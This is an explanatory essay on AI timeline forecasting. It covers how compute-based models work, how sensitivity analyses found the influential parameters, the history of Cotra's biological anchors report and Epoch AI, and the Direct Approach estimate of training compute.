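# How findings about the most influential parameters redirected AI forecasting research

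## Timeline models, influential parameters and what counts as narrowing

AI timeline forecasting tries to estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced level of capability. One common target is transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters survey experts, some run prediction markets, and others build timeline models, which calculate a probability distribution over arrival dates from assumptions about the inputs to AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that forecasts of human-level AI had shifted over five years from mid-century toward the near term. Models based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047.

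Every timeline model needs parameters, which are numbers it takes as inputs, such as the growth rate of spending on chips. Nobody knows the precise values of most parameters, but a few can account for nearly all the uncertainty in the date the model predicts. Once forecasters identify those few, the obvious next step is to measure them.

### How a compute-based model works

Modern AI systems learn through training, in which a program adjusts itself over an enormous number of examples or attempts. Each attempt costs calculations. Researchers count these in FLOP (one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, a basic step of arithmetic) and refer to the total as training compute. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Forecasters like compute partly because they can count it. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* points out, data and algorithms have no comparable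 standard units. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI trends.)

A compute-based model compares the compute needed to train a given kind of AI with the compute a developer could put into a single training run in each future year. The first quantity, called the training-compute requirement, is measured in FLOP and assumes the algorithms of a stated year. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains the comparison to lay readers by saying that transformative AI becomes likely when AI labs can afford the training run.

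The gap between the compute required and the compute used in the biggest training run closes because developers spend more, chips deliver more FLOP per dollar, and better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) graphs this with falling lines for the requirement and a rising line for the biggest training run, and the point where they cross marks the date the requirement is met. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same basic structure. It combines a compute requirement with projections of algorithmic progress, investment and compute cost to estimate the probability that developers can meet the requirement in each future year.

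Forecasters often simplify the bookkeeping with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. The requirement then stays put and only the available compute moves. Suppose the largest training run today uses C effective FLOP, the requirement is R, and effective compute grows by a factor of 10^g every year. After T years the largest run uses C × 10^(gT), which equals R when gT = log₁₀(R/C). Write D for that logarithm, the remaining gap in orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the whole model shrinks to a division:

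**T = D / g**

Here T is the number of years until arrival and g is the yearly growth of effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Growth factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Epoch AI's figures of 3.6-fold yearly growth in physical compute and 3.0-fold yearly growth in efficiency. These are about 0.56 and 0.48 orders of magnitude, so g is slightly above 1.

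Real models let g change over time. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy would slow growth, while AI that helps with AI research would speed it up. Arrival then comes when total growth over the years reaches D. A rough proportionality can still hold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that if compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon (the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people). A more basic weakness is that compute may not be the bottleneck. Karnofsky notes that developers also need researchers, experiments and a workable way of giving an AI huge numbers of tries at the task that matters.

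### A worked example

Suppose that D is between 7 and 13 and g is 0.5. Dividing D by g puts arrival 14 to 26 years away. If researchers then study growth in effective compute and find that g is really 1.0, arrival is 7 to 13 years away. The range has halved from 12 years to 6, although nobody has learned anything about D. The latest date is still 1.86 times as far off as the earliest.

These growth rates are close to real ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the models that Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson published in 2020 and 2023 assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data showed 10.7-fold growth. Those rates equal 0.56 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. The blog estimates the gap at roughly twelve orders of magnitude, so under the formula the correction shortens the time needed to close it from about 22 years to about 12.

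The ratio did not change because log T = log D − log g, so a new value for g shifts the whole distribution of log T without changing its width. Only a narrower range for D or g can narrow it. If D and g are both uncertain and independent, the ratio of highest to lowest value for T is the product of their ratios.

| Assumption | D | g | Years to arrival | Width in years | Latest ÷ earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
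| Starting point | 7–13 | 0.5 | 14–26 | 12 | 1.86 |
| Growth is faster | 7–13 | 1.0 | 7–13 | 6 | 1.86 |
| Growth is slower | 7–13 | 0.4 | 17.5–32.5 | 15 | 1.86 |
| Gap is better known | 9–11 | 0.5 | 18–22 | 4 | 1.22 |
| Growth is uncertain too | 7–13 | 0.4–0.6 | 11.7–32.5 | 20.8 | 2.79 |

### Finding the influential parameters

A sensitivity finding is a result, formal or informal, that a model's output depends mainly on certain parameters. The simplest way to get one is to change a single input and hold the rest fixed. With D = 10 and g = 0.5, arrival is 20 years away. Adding one order of magnitude to D makes it 22 years, and cutting g to 0.4 makes it 25. The larger effect of changing g depends on how far the modeller chose to move each input. A 10% change in either one changes T by about 10%, so in this formula the more influential parameter is the one with the larger proportional uncertainty.

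The alternative, Monte Carlo analysis, varies all the parameters at once. The modeller gives each parameter a probability distribution, and a computer draws a value from each, calculates a date and repeats this thousands of times. The most influential parameters are those whose values correlate most strongly with the dates. Epoch AI's website for Davidson's model includes both methods. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lists a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 samples and what Epoch AI calls a "superficial sensitivity analysis" of the parameters.

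METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a mixed method. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, set each of the model's parameters to a series of values in turn and sampled the others. The two that delayed the forecast most were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how slowly gains in capability turn into automated research tasks. The division of research output between labour and compute mattered surprisingly little, because both inputs grow quickly in the model. METR also gives an example of extreme sensitivity from the more elaborate AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. Changing only the one that governs whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

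Either method can miss an influential parameter, because the analysis reflects only the uncertainty that the modeller put in. Matthew Barnett made this criticism of Cotra's 2020 report in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra gave the compute requirement an extremely wide distribution but entered single numbers for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so those inputs could not add to the spread of dates, however uncertain they were. In the example, someone who fixes g at 0.5 will conclude that all the uncertainty comes from D. According to Astral Codex Ten, a formal analysis with distributions would plausibly have shown that the growth inputs were crucial. The blogger nostalgebraist instead made the point informally, in a critique. Sarma and colleagues recommend transparent sensitivity analyses as part of independent stress-testing, with scrutiny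 on the scale that climate and macroeconomic models receive.

Influence alone does not make a parameter worth studying. The compute requirement for transformative AI is highly influential, but nobody has trained such a system, so there is nothing to measure directly. Growth in effective compute can be estimated from chip prices, the size of known training runs, and the compute that newer algorithms need to match older results. The share of AI research that AI can already do falls between these two. To estimate it, METR suggests randomised trials of how much AI tools speed up work, records of people using coding agents, and asking employees of AI companies. A parameter that is both influential and measurable looks like the best use of a researcher's time, since a modest study could change the forecast a lot. The risk is that researchers will choose parameters mainly because they are easy to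 measure. In the last row of the table, measuring g perfectly would reduce the ratio of latest to earliest date from 2.79 to 1.86, and further work on g could not reduce it any more.

### Whether the finding prompted the research

When a study of a parameter follows a sensitivity finding about it, the timing is weak evidence that the finding prompted the study. A researcher's stated motive is better evidence. In the discussion under Barnett's comment, the researcher behind a series of posts called "TAI and Compute" recalled that Cotra had described the hardware forecasts as the least informed part of the report, and wrote that this was "partially the reason" for starting to look into the subject. It was only part of the motive, and people do reconstruct their motives afterwards, but a remark like this rules out pure coincidence.

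Timing can rule out influence more easily than it can confirm it. Cotra's report cannot have prompted its main source on algorithmic progress, a measurement that Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had already published in 2020. It may have prompted later measurements of the same quantity. Funding and personal contact provide further evidence. If the organisation that commissioned a timeline model then paid for a study of the model's weakest input, the link is fairly strong, though a funder may also back forecasting in general without any particular parameter in mind. Shared staff and advisers show that the modellers and the measurers were in contact, which makes influence possible but doesn't establish why a study was done. Epoch AI's explainer on Cotra's report, for instance, thanks Cotra for detailed feedback.

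The hardest question to settle is what research would have happened without the sensitivity findings. AI developers need to know how fast algorithms improve to plan their training runs, and investors care about chip prices whether or not they care about transformative AI. Where such demand exists, a sensitivity finding may have changed only when somebody did the work, whether they published it, or whether they reported it in a form that a timeline model could use. Those effects are real, but smaller than starting a new line of research.

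### Whether anything narrowed

Research on an influential parameter can have several results that are easy to confuse. Input narrowing reduces the uncertainty range for the parameter itself, and output narrowing reduces the range for the forecast date. A shift moves the central estimate, usually reported as the median, and can happen without either kind of narrowing.

Narrowing an input can narrow the output much less. In the last row of the table, if careful measurement halved the uncertainty in the growth parameter g, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.45–0.55, arrival would be 12.7 to 28.9 years away, a range of about 16 years instead of 21. The uncertainty about the date would fall by less than a quarter, because D would be as uncertain as before.

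A shift in the forecast can also be mistaken for narrowing. When g went from 0.5 to 1.0, the range in years halved only because all the forecast dates had moved closer. Had the same quality of research found g = 0.4, the range would have widened from 12 years to 15. Members of the AI Futures Project made a similar point when a reader asked whether another year of data would reduce their uncertainty. They expected it to on average, but said their uncertainty "could easily go up", particularly if the evidence favoured later dates, because growth in compute and labour slows the further ahead they project, which spreads the probability over more years. Forecasters can also become more confident without their forecast moving much. In its delayed update for the second quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and said that better modelling and evidence had left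 it "somewhat more confident". This describes how much the forecasters trust their estimate, and it would count as output narrowing only if the range of dates also shrank.

Shifting a forecast can still be more useful than narrowing it. Cotra said in the interview Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that the main threshold for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Cotra worked, was whether transformative AI had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within 10 to 20 years. In the example, the range of 14 to 26 years straddles the 20-year mark, while the range of 7 to 13 years falls entirely before it. Correcting g would therefore let the funder answer its question, even though the ratio of latest to earliest date stayed at 1.86.

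Forecast dates also change for reasons other than new measurements. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, and attributed the change mainly to better modelling of AI research automation, with new data playing a smaller part. Crediting a change to a measurement therefore requires rerunning the old model with only that number updated. John Crox came close to this in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), where faster growth in compute and algorithms, before any other revision, moved the date in Davidson's model from 2040 to late 2034. The range for D can also narrow simply because time passes. If effective compute grows by eight orders of magnitude and transformative AI has not appeared, values of D between 7 and 8 are ruled out, even if nobody has studied the parameter.

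## The 2020 biological anchors report and the founding of Epoch

Much of the forecasting research of the early 2020s responded to the report on AI timelines that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy. Cotra worked on it from about May 2019 to July 2020 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*), starting about three months after OpenAI released GPT-2 and finishing about a month after GPT-3 came out. She posted a draft online in September 2020 as *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors*.

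Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow ten times as fast, so that output doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Because that event is hard to forecast directly, Cotra instead estimated the year in which a developer could afford to train one AI model that would have this effect once people were running copies of it everywhere. Cotra told Filan that transformative AI could arrive earlier than that year if several specialised systems together had the same effect, or later if developers had the compute but lacked suitable data and training environments.

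### The four components

The calculation starts from how much compute training would require with 2020 algorithms. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The median estimate is about 10²⁸ FLOP if training means one person's growth to adulthood, and about 10⁴¹ if it means the whole evolution of animals with neurons. Cotra called these estimates biological anchors, added four more between them, and combined all six into a probability distribution that spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

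The other three components are algorithmic progress, compute prices and spending, which together determine when a developer could pay for that much compute. The assumptions below come from the interview and from Epoch AI's analysis of the report.

| Component | Cotra's assumption | Main basis | Form in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute requirement (2020 algorithms) | Anchor medians from about 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP | The brain, evolution, and trends in training AI models | Probability distribution |
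| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2–3 years, up to a cap | One study of image classifiers | One value per year for each anchor |
| Compute prices | Halve about every 2.5 years, levelling off after six orders of magnitude | Past hardware trends | One value per year |
| Spending on one training run | Starts at $1 billion, doubles every 2–2.5 years, stops near 1% of the largest economy's GDP | Past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project | One value per year |

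The caps on hardware and algorithmic progress were guesses. Cotra reasoned that hardware had improved by roughly twelve orders of magnitude in the previous 75 years and assumed that it would improve by half as many in the next 80. Cotra told Filan that there was "basically nothing to go on" for algorithms. Cotra also allowed for breakthroughs, as distinct from steady improvement, by setting the probability that none of the anchors would be enough at 10% for 2020 and lowering it to 3% by 2100.

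According to Epoch AI, the combined components gave a 10% chance that a developer could afford the training run by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The probability was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra remembered the model's median as 2053 and rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Open Philanthropy paid most attention to the probability by 2036, which Cotra put at roughly 15%. Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and Open Philanthropy was already working on that assumption before the report.

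### What Cotra thought mattered most

When Filan asked which parameters were most important, Cotra named the computing speed of the brain, in FLOP per second, because every anchor depends on it directly or indirectly. Open Philanthropy had already assigned that question to another researcher, Joseph Carlsmith, whose central estimate was about 10¹⁵. Cotra's next choice was effective horizon length, which is how long an AI has to act before it gets any sign of whether it is succeeding. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but a program learning StarCraft may have to play for ten minutes to find out whether it won. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds. Nobody had studied horizon length directly, and Cotra said doing so would be the most valuable thing researchers on scaling laws (the regular relationships between a model's size, data and performance)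 could do for timeline forecasting.

Both of these parameters belong to the compute requirement. Cotra compared how little was known about the other three components and called algorithmic progress "probably the worst". In the report, Cotra wrote that it had received the least time of the four components and very little research. The estimated rate came mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months. Cotra knew of only one other systematic attempt to measure the rate, a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, and relied on another researcher's reading of it, which put halving times at 13 to 36 months.

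Cotra then lowered the rate. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but they could not do so for a transformative model because none existed. Halving the compute for such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Cotra added that there was "massive room for judgment" here and that some readers would prefer to raise the rate.

During the interview, Cotra changed some of the spreadsheet's inputs. Raising the initial budget from $1 billion to $100 billion lifted the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. Doubling spending every year instead of every two and a half raised the probability by 2036 from about 20% to 25%. (These were quick readings, which may be why the starting figure is higher than 15%.) Filan asked what would happen without algorithmic progress, and removing it cut the probability to about 12%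 by 2036 and 60% by 2100. "Basically everything is a big deal, I think," Cotra said at one point. Neither of them tried a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

### How Epoch began

While Cotra was answering questions about the report, Jaime Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos were recording how many parameters notable machine-learning models had, in a small volunteer project. (These parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an AI model, not the inputs to a forecast.) In *Parameter count of ML systems through time*, Sevilla asked for helpers who could spare an hour a week and mentioned *AI and compute*, OpenAI's study of growth in training compute, as earlier work. In June 2021 Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, which covers 139 systems and is now on Epoch AI's website. They planned to add training compute and dataset size.

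Sevilla and six others founded Epoch AI, then called Epoch, in April 2022. They had already published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which analysed the training compute of more than 100 models. In its founding statement, Epoch AI said it would collect data on trends in machine learning and build quantitative forecasting models of when advanced AI will arrive. The trend data would supply values for the forecasting models' parameters, and building those models would show which trends most needed analysis. Epoch AI thus planned to use sensitivity findings to decide what to measure.

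Cotra's report was one of the first models the new organisation analysed. Anson Ho, another founder, drew diagrams of how its assumptions fitted together. He did the same for Open Philanthropy's report on semi-informative priors, a method that forecasts AI from little more than how long people have been trying to build it and with what resources. Cotra's draft had already influenced work on AI governance, but Ho thought few people had read it in full because it ran to more than 200 pages.

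Ho's account largely kept Cotra's priorities. It described the requirement as the significantly trickier half of the problem and affordability as relatively straightforward, because there were clear trends to extrapolate. It treated horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty. Ho warned that trends can break, and noted that Epoch AI had recently found OpenAI's estimate of compute growth too aggressive. But a reader of the dissection in mid-2022 would not have concluded that the rate of algorithmic progress was the model's weakest number.

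### What the report prompted

Cotra's draft came before the dataset and could have influenced it, but the stated motives were different. Sevilla and colleagues chose parameter counts because earlier work had linked them to performance and they were easy to find. They hoped to separate progress due to better algorithms from progress due to larger models. Their references include both of OpenAI's studies, on compute and on efficiency, but not Cotra's report. Sevilla's funding came from a European research programme with no connection to Open Philanthropy. Epoch's *Trends in Machine Learning*, a collection of its publications, likewise gives previous work on scaling as the motive for studying parameters, compute and data. Readers still saw the link to Cotra. The page for *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the draft, lists comments from 27 and 28 June 2021 that cite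 the post in the discussion of the new dataset.

The evidence of influence is better for some of the individual founders. Lennart Heim traced the "Transformative AI and Compute" posts of September 2021 partly to Cotra's doubts about the hardware forecasts. Cotra had spent the least time on algorithms, though, so those doubts did not necessarily direct people to the weakest estimate. Marius Hobbhahn spent part of 2022 rebuilding Cotra's model with different inputs. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Neil Thompson, who studies the economics of computing, advised the organisation.

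Open Philanthropy also funded Epoch. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $1,960,000 in June 2022 for research on machine-learning trends and on forecasting transformative AI. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* mentions no other grant and lists 13 staff, equivalent to nine working full time. Open Philanthropy later gave a further $6,922,565 for general support and $188,558 for "worldview investigations" about AI. The 2022 grant page places the award under risks from advanced AI and does not mention Cotra's report or any parameter in it. General support lets an organisation choose its own questions, so the grant is only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted a particular number.

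Cotra described one project with a closer connection to the report. Since the report was finished, Open Philanthropy had been working with a grantee, whom Cotra did not name, to collect data on algorithmic progress, which nobody had done systematically. The grantee was identifying the basic algorithms that companies rely on, such as search, and tracing how the number of steps each one needs had fallen since about 1950. Mathematicians have proved a lower limit for some algorithms, so researchers can also use the data to tell when one of these can't be improved any further in this way. Cotra had flagged a weak input, and Open Philanthropy then paid for data on it. But the data concerned classical algorithms, and researchers would need another step to get from faster sorting or searching to the cost of training a neural network.

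The measurement of compute trends would probably have gone ahead without Cotra, since Sevilla's group had started it for other reasons and OpenAI had published on the same subject. Her report probably gave the numbers a use, as inputs to a working model, and it came from an organisation willing to pay for more of them. It is much harder to say whether the dataset would have grown beyond an hour a week of volunteer time without that.

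### The parameter that the model could not show

Critics later argued that the report had directed attention to the wrong parameter. Nostalgebraist's main complaint was that the model only restated the assumption that Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward cheaper computing, would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to re-run evolution. Almost as an aside, nostalgebraist observed that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in February 2026 that the main objection was wrong but the aside was right, because Moore's Law had held up well enough and the rate of algorithmic progress was "where all the action was".

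Hobbhahn had reached a similar view in 2022, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Hobbhahn thought progress was faster in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, than in the vision models Cotra used. Cotra's estimate also left out gains from better software for running AI on specialised chips and from AI systems that help with research. Hobbhahn shortened the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency from the 2 to 3.5 years listed for Cotra to between 1.3 and 1.6 years. Together with a lower compute requirement and different weights on the anchors, this moved the median from about 2052 to 2036. Because several inputs changed at once, the difference can't be attributed to algorithms alone.

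Hobbhahn also criticized the model, as Barnett had, for treating compute prices and algorithmic efficiency as "static singular values", which left it overconfident. Hobbhahn added some spread by hand to a separate, personal forecast, with a median of about 2041. Hobbhahn's own work soon showed the need for a range. The 2022 post predicted that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra had assumed, but Hobbhahn withdrew the prediction in December 2023 because it ignored the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips had come to use.

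Because only the requirement varied, any ranking of the inputs by their contribution to uncertainty would have put it first.

Alexander's suggestion that distributions would have exposed the growth rates is only partly convincing. If Cotra had used the full range of halving times in Grace's survey, 13 to 36 months, progress over 30 years would have come to between three and about eight orders of magnitude, ignoring the caps. That spread would have been visible in the results and would have mattered for the early dates that Open Philanthropy cared about, but the requirement would still have looked more uncertain. The range would also have been too slow, since Epoch AI later estimated threefold yearly gains, which means a halving time of under eight months. To include that rate, Cotra would have needed a long tail toward fast progress. The reasons given in the report all favoured slower rates,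 although Hernandez and Brown had also found faster gains for some newer kinds of system.

Cotra's downward adjustment explains about three-tenths of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest was already in the image-classifier measurement, where a halving every 16 months is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Alexander puts Cotra's adjusted rate at 1.3-fold, against the later estimate of 3.0-fold. Better judgement about the existing evidence would have helped a little, but most of the improvement had to come from measuring a different kind of AI.

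### The defence of the report

In the post releasing the draft, Cotra warned that many inputs "aren't pinned down well" because most of the effort had gone into the structure. The report came with a Python model and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers. The research organisation Ought connected the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that users could also see what other people had entered. One commenter compared the framework to a climate model and argued that even someone who thought data was the real bottleneck could use it by changing the inputs. Hobbhahn's revision used Cotra's code and kept most of the structure. On the blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky cautioned that transformative AI could come much earlier or later than the model implied, for reasons outside it, such as a breakthrough in algorithm design.

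Being able to adjust an input is most useful to someone who already suspects it is wrong. Most people knew the report by its median of 2050, and if Ho was right that few had read the whole draft, few had seen the paragraph where Cotra admitted how little work had gone into the algorithmic rate. Alexander credits Cotra with doing a sensitivity analysis "at least in spirit", but notes that the model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the 2026 median.

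A commenter on Astral Codex Ten questioned whether a correct rate would have changed the published forecast at all. The commenter suggested that social pressure may have favoured a reasonable-sounding date, and that Cotra might have adjusted other inputs until the model gave one. The commenter did not accuse anyone of deceit or claim to know whether this had happened. Some of what Cotra told Filan fits the suggestion. The 2036 probability agreed with what Open Philanthropy already believed, and Cotra said it would have been worrying if the chosen weights on the anchors had given a very different answer from equal weights, though comparing the two is also an ordinary robustness check. In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040. Cotra's first listed reason was a lower bar for what counts as transformative. AI that automates most machine-learning research would be enough, because it would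 speed up everything else.

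## The compute needed to train transformative AI

Cotra and Ho both treated the training-compute requirement as the hard part of the forecast. The medians of Cotra's six anchors range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a gap of thirteen orders of magnitude. Cotra expected effective compute to grow by about 0.56 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate it would take 23 years to cross the gap, so two readers who differed only in their choice of anchor could disagree about the date by more than two decades.

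### The six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used one formula for four of the anchors:

**Training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)**

F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, H is the effective horizon length in seconds, and P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model. The bracket is the number of horizon-long samples needed for training. Cotra estimated K and α from evidence on how much data larger models need. With α at about 0.8, a model ten times as large needs roughly six times as many samples.

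Cotra set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the central estimate for the human brain, to allow for the cruder designs of 2020. For three of the anchors, Cotra assumed existing neural networks scaled up to that speed, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and varied only the horizon. The genome anchor keeps a long horizon but has only 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes, a far smaller space than all possible brains.

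Cotra calculated the other two anchors without the formula. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years) performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because AI systems learn from far more data than a child does (GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read). The resulting median was 10²⁷, which rose to about 10²⁸ after Cotra gave less weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

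| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000, then adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Median horizon of 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 750 million parameters, horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Median horizon of 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
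| Neural network, long horizon | Median horizon of one year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than evolution used | – | 10% |

Cotra said the weights depended on intuitions that differ from person to person. The long-horizon anchor was the "naive default" because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution presumably selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so comparing how well two models learn might take as much simulated time. Cotra gave the medium horizon more weight because developers might find shortcuts, such as rewarding early signs of long-term success or training short steps of reasoning and chaining them together.

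Nobody knew how much compute the shortcuts would save. Cotra sketched a model in which a fraction q of the training data teaches the skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains teaches the next shortest, and so on. If q is 0.8, the overall horizon is 15 minutes, and if q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years. The compute requirement is proportional to the horizon, so the unmeasured value of q can change it by about five orders of magnitude.

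### Research on the biological figures

Cotra had named the brain's computing speed as the most important input. Carlsmith (2020) estimated that speed in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, and described the link between the compute needed to run a system and the compute needed to train it as central to Open Philanthropy's interest in the question. Carlsmith clearly did this study because a timeline model needed the estimate, although no sensitivity finding had been published first.

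Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a number of FLOP per second that would be enough to do any task a brain can do. Studying the brain can give such a number, but finding the minimum is harder because a more efficient design might need less compute.

Carlsmith's preferred method counts the signals that neurons send each other through synapses. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so the brain handles 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, that comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. As a check, Carlsmith scaled up from neural networks that imitate the retina and got 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which is weak evidence that the main range is too low. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10%.

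Cotra's formula amplifies the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate. A model with a higher F also has more parameters and so needs more data, and Cotra estimated that a tenfold change in F changes training FLOP about a hundredfold. Carlsmith's main range of four orders of magnitude therefore becomes about eight. Forecasters could do little to narrow this range themselves, because the obstacles lie in neuroscience. For example, researchers cannot reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving.

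The evolution anchor got much less attention. Cotra had spent less time on it than on any other anchor and expected that further research could easily improve the estimates. In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt reviewed criticisms of the anchor and made an alternative estimate from thermodynamics in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. They worked about ten hours a week for two months in a mentorship programme connected with Epoch AI, then posted the paper as a draft, not expecting to spend much more time on it.

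### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett, who had criticised the width of Cotra's distribution, later proposed a method that does not rely on biology. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) argued for an alternative because Cotra's anchors spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude, and because models of that type forecast only the end point and so could not be tested on earlier milestones. The paper's method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert cannot tell from a human's.

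The derivation starts from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is high when it gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. The law relates loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, which Barnett and Besiroglu take to be the unpredictability of human writing. The sum of the other two terms is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is also the average amount of evidence each token gives a perfect judge about whether a human or the model wrote the text.

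A judge who starts at even odds and reads until 90% sure needs the odds to reach nine to one. On a logarithmic scale, that takes about 2.2 units of evidence, or 1.8 on average once the judge's occasional wrong verdicts are included. The number of tokens a perfect judge needs is therefore about 1.8 divided by the KL divergence per token. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this length by a "slowdown factor". The result is the model's k-performance, the length of text at which an expert can reliably spot the machine.

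The last step is to choose a length at which passing the test would matter and find the compute needed to pass at that length. Training a model of size N on an amount of data D takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and the developer divides this between size and data to minimize loss. With the exponents that Epoch AI uses (0.34 and 0.28), the KL divergence is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, so fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times as much compute.

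That steepness makes the answer very sensitive to the two remaining inputs. Epoch AI estimated both by polling its staff. The median slowdown factor was 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 10 and 290. For the length, the staff started from a typical scientific paper of about 5,600 tokens and gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000, whose midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 21,000. With these values, the formula gives the following requirements in FLOP.

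| Length of text | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 10³³ | 10²⁸ | 10²³ |
| 5,600 tokens | 10³⁶ | 10³¹ | 10²⁶ |
| 21,000 tokens | 10³⁹ | 10³⁵ | 10³⁰ |
| 222,000 tokens | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁷ |

The central value of about 10³⁵ FLOP is close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. If the two guesses are independent, the middle 80% of the distribution covers about 18 orders of magnitude, so the new method did little to narrow the range. Barnett and Besiroglu then adjusted the distribution because transformative AI had not yet arrived, but the plot still stretches from about 10²³ to 10⁵⁸ FLOP.

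The derivation depends on several assumptions. The scaling law must continue for many more orders of magnitude, and a law fitted to internet text must apply to scientific writing. Human judges must be slower than an ideal judge by a constant factor. Most importantly, a model that experts cannot tell from a scientist must be as competent as one. A model could be as competent as a scientist without writing like one, just as a program can beat people at Go without playing like them, so the method gives only an upper bound. Epoch AI allowed for this by multiplying each requirement's distance from 10²⁵, measured in orders of magnitude, by five-sevenths. This lowers a requirement of 10³⁵ to about 10³², a thousandfold reduction based on judgement.

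Barnett and Besiroglu claimed that their method's main advantage was that experiments could cut the uncertainty by several orders of magnitude. In one proposed experiment, volunteers would read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a machine wrote it. Comparing the volunteers with the ideal judge would give the slowdown factor. Researchers could also apply the method to chess and Go and compare the predicted compute with what AI systems needed.

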